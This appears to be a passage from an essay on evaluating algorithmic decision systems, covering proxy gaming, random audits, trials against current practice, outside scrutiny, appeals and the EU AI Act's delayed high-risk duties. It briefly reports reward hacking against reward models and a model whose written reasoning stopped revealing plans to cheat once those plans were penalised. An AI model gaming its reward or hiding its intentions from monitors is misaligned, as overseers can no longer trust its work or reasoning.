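A valid measure can become invalid once people learn that it affects them. COMPAS, for example, has asked defendants how far they agree with harsh statements about violence, and a defendant can easily guess which answer is safer. David Manheim, who helped distinguish the four ways a proxy fails, has suggested ways to build better measures, including keeping a measure secret, choosing at random what to check, combining several measures, and settling the exact formula only afterwards.

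Random checks could help the company whose call-centre agents cut difficult calls short to meet a time target. Suppose an agent gains €2 in bonus for each call cut short. If the company rings back one customer in ten, chosen at random, and deducts €25 whenever the problem remains unsolved, the agent loses an average of €2.50 for each call cut short, which is more than the bonus.

Each method has drawbacks. A secret measure is hard to appeal against. Combining measures helps only if they have different weaknesses, so adding hospital bills to doctors' bills would not have corrected for unequal access to care. None of these methods would have helped in the pneumonia case, because nobody was gaming the measure.

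The evidence for these checks is mostly reasoning and examples. One of the few direct measurements comes from OpenAI's experiments with reward models, where better measures delayed the decline in quality but did not prevent it.

### Trials against present practice

Only a comparison with present practice can show whether a system is better than what it replaces, however flawed or accurate it is. Amsterdam's pilot was valuable, despite its weaknesses, because it provided that comparison. The model had looked more promising in an earlier test on old data than it did in the pilot.

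Randomised trials of school warning systems have found limited benefits. Perdomo and colleagues describe one that began in 2014 with 73 schools and about 38,000 pupils in three Midwestern states. Roughly half of the schools introduced a warning system. After a year, chronic absence had fallen slightly in these schools, but the system had no effect on suspensions or the share of pupils with low grades. A two-year trial in 41 schools had similar results.

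A trial also tests how people respond to a system, which no study of old records can do. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) studied bail judges who received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not others. In borderline cases, a recommendation of leniency increased lenient decisions by 50%. Albright thinks the recommendation protected judges from blame if a released defendant committed a violent crime. An institution might therefore change its decisions considerably just by turning a score into advice. The service firms' experience with managers who overruled a hiring test suggests that giving people more discretion does not always help.

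The main drawback of trials is that they can be slow and large. A lender may have to wait years to see who repays. If a school system randomised individual pupils, it would need about 1,250 in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an increase in the graduation rate from 70% to 75%, and about 33,000 in each group for an increase from 70% to 71%. Randomising whole schools would require more pupils.

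Some institutions could get a comparison group with little extra effort. Wang and colleagues suggest partial lotteries for scarce places, in which everyone who meets a minimum standard has the same chance, because nobody can reliably rank the people who qualify. A lottery would also let a university measure the benefit of a place by comparing qualified applicants who won one with those who did not. The AMS could have measured the benefit of a course in the same way.

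### Watching an outcome the system does not train on

Once a system is in use, its operator can track an outcome that is close to the goal but is not used in training, such as re-arrests in the bail study or injuries in Allegheny County. If the outcome is used in training, it may stop being informative, as happened with a model's written reasoning once researchers penalised plans to cheat.

Outsiders are often better than the operator at finding a system's faults. The health software company Epic claimed an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for a tool that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. According to Wang and colleagues, a study in 2021 measured 0.63, and after further press coverage Epic stopped selling the tool in its one-size-fits-all form. Oregon withdrew a child welfare tool after others criticised a similar one in Allegheny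 County.

In 2022 Redden and colleagues at Cardiff University examined 61 automated systems that public bodies had paused or cancelled. Doubts about effectiveness were the most common reason, and protests, press investigations and court cases also played a part. These systems are not a representative sample, because they were paused or cancelled only after someone paid attention to them. A system that nobody outside the agency can examine may be just as bad and still be running. The findings support giving researchers and journalists access, but they cannot show how many faulty systems those people would find.

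### Appeals

An appeal is the last chance to correct a mistake about a particular person. Wang and colleagues think it requires an explanation of the decision, access to the data behind it and a practical way to have errors corrected. None of the eight systems they examined seemed to do enough to meet these requirements. They cite the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused about 30,000 parents of fraud. Many decisions rested on incorrect data that parents could not challenge, and the government resigned over the affair in 2021.

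Appeals work best against errors of fact, such as a wrong income or somebody else's criminal record. They do little about a badly chosen label. If a system decides who gets extra care by predicting spending, a patient with a low score can't point to a mistake when the prediction was correct, and may never learn that the score existed.

Appeals also help only the people who make them. In the earlier example of a fraud system that flags 882 innocent claimants, 794 would remain wrongly flagged if one in ten appealed and every appeal succeeded. An office should not treat a low number of appeals as a sign of accuracy, because the people who find forms and officials hardest to deal with are the least likely to appeal.

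### What European law requires

The European Union has written several of these checks into its AI Act, but most of the relevant duties do not apply yet. According to Legiscope's summary, the uses of AI that the Act treats as high-risk include admissions and scoring in education, recruitment and dismissal, and access to social benefits. Developers of such systems will have to manage risks, document how the system works, use suitable data, reach an appropriate level of accuracy and make human oversight possible. Public bodies will have to assess the effects on people's fundamental rights before they use one.

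These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July, postponed them because technical standards were late and some countries had not yet set up authorities to enforce the rules.

| Date | What applies to hiring, education and benefit systems |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on a few practices, such as some forms of social scoring |
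| 27 July 2026 | Wider permission to use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias |
| 2 December 2027 | The high-risk duties, for new systems and for older ones whose design changes significantly |
| 2 August 2030 | The high-risk duties, for all systems intended for public authorities |

The permission to use sensitive data removes an obstacle to tests like those in Amsterdam, but it does not oblige anyone to look for bias, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) points out. The Act's right to an explanation has not been postponed, but it probably has little practical effect for now because it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define them do not apply until December 2027. The GDPR's limits on automated decisions, which were at issue in Austria, still apply.

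The new regulation lists the risks that the high-risk rules address, including bias, unpredictable behaviour, inaccuracy, vulnerability to attack and a lack of transparency. This is close to Naughton's diagnosis. The choice of target gets less attention, though the Act does require developers to examine their assumptions about what their data are meant to measure. A conscientious developer could use that duty to ask whether spending is a good measure of need. The Act does not require a trial comparing a system with current practice, so a system could comply without anyone having shown that it helps.

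The high-risk requirements may never apply to older private systems. A company that puts a hiring tool on the market before 2 December 2027, for example, can keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting them, as long as it does not significantly change the design. Public authorities have no such permanent exemption, but a benefits office that already uses a score may have until August 2030 to comply.
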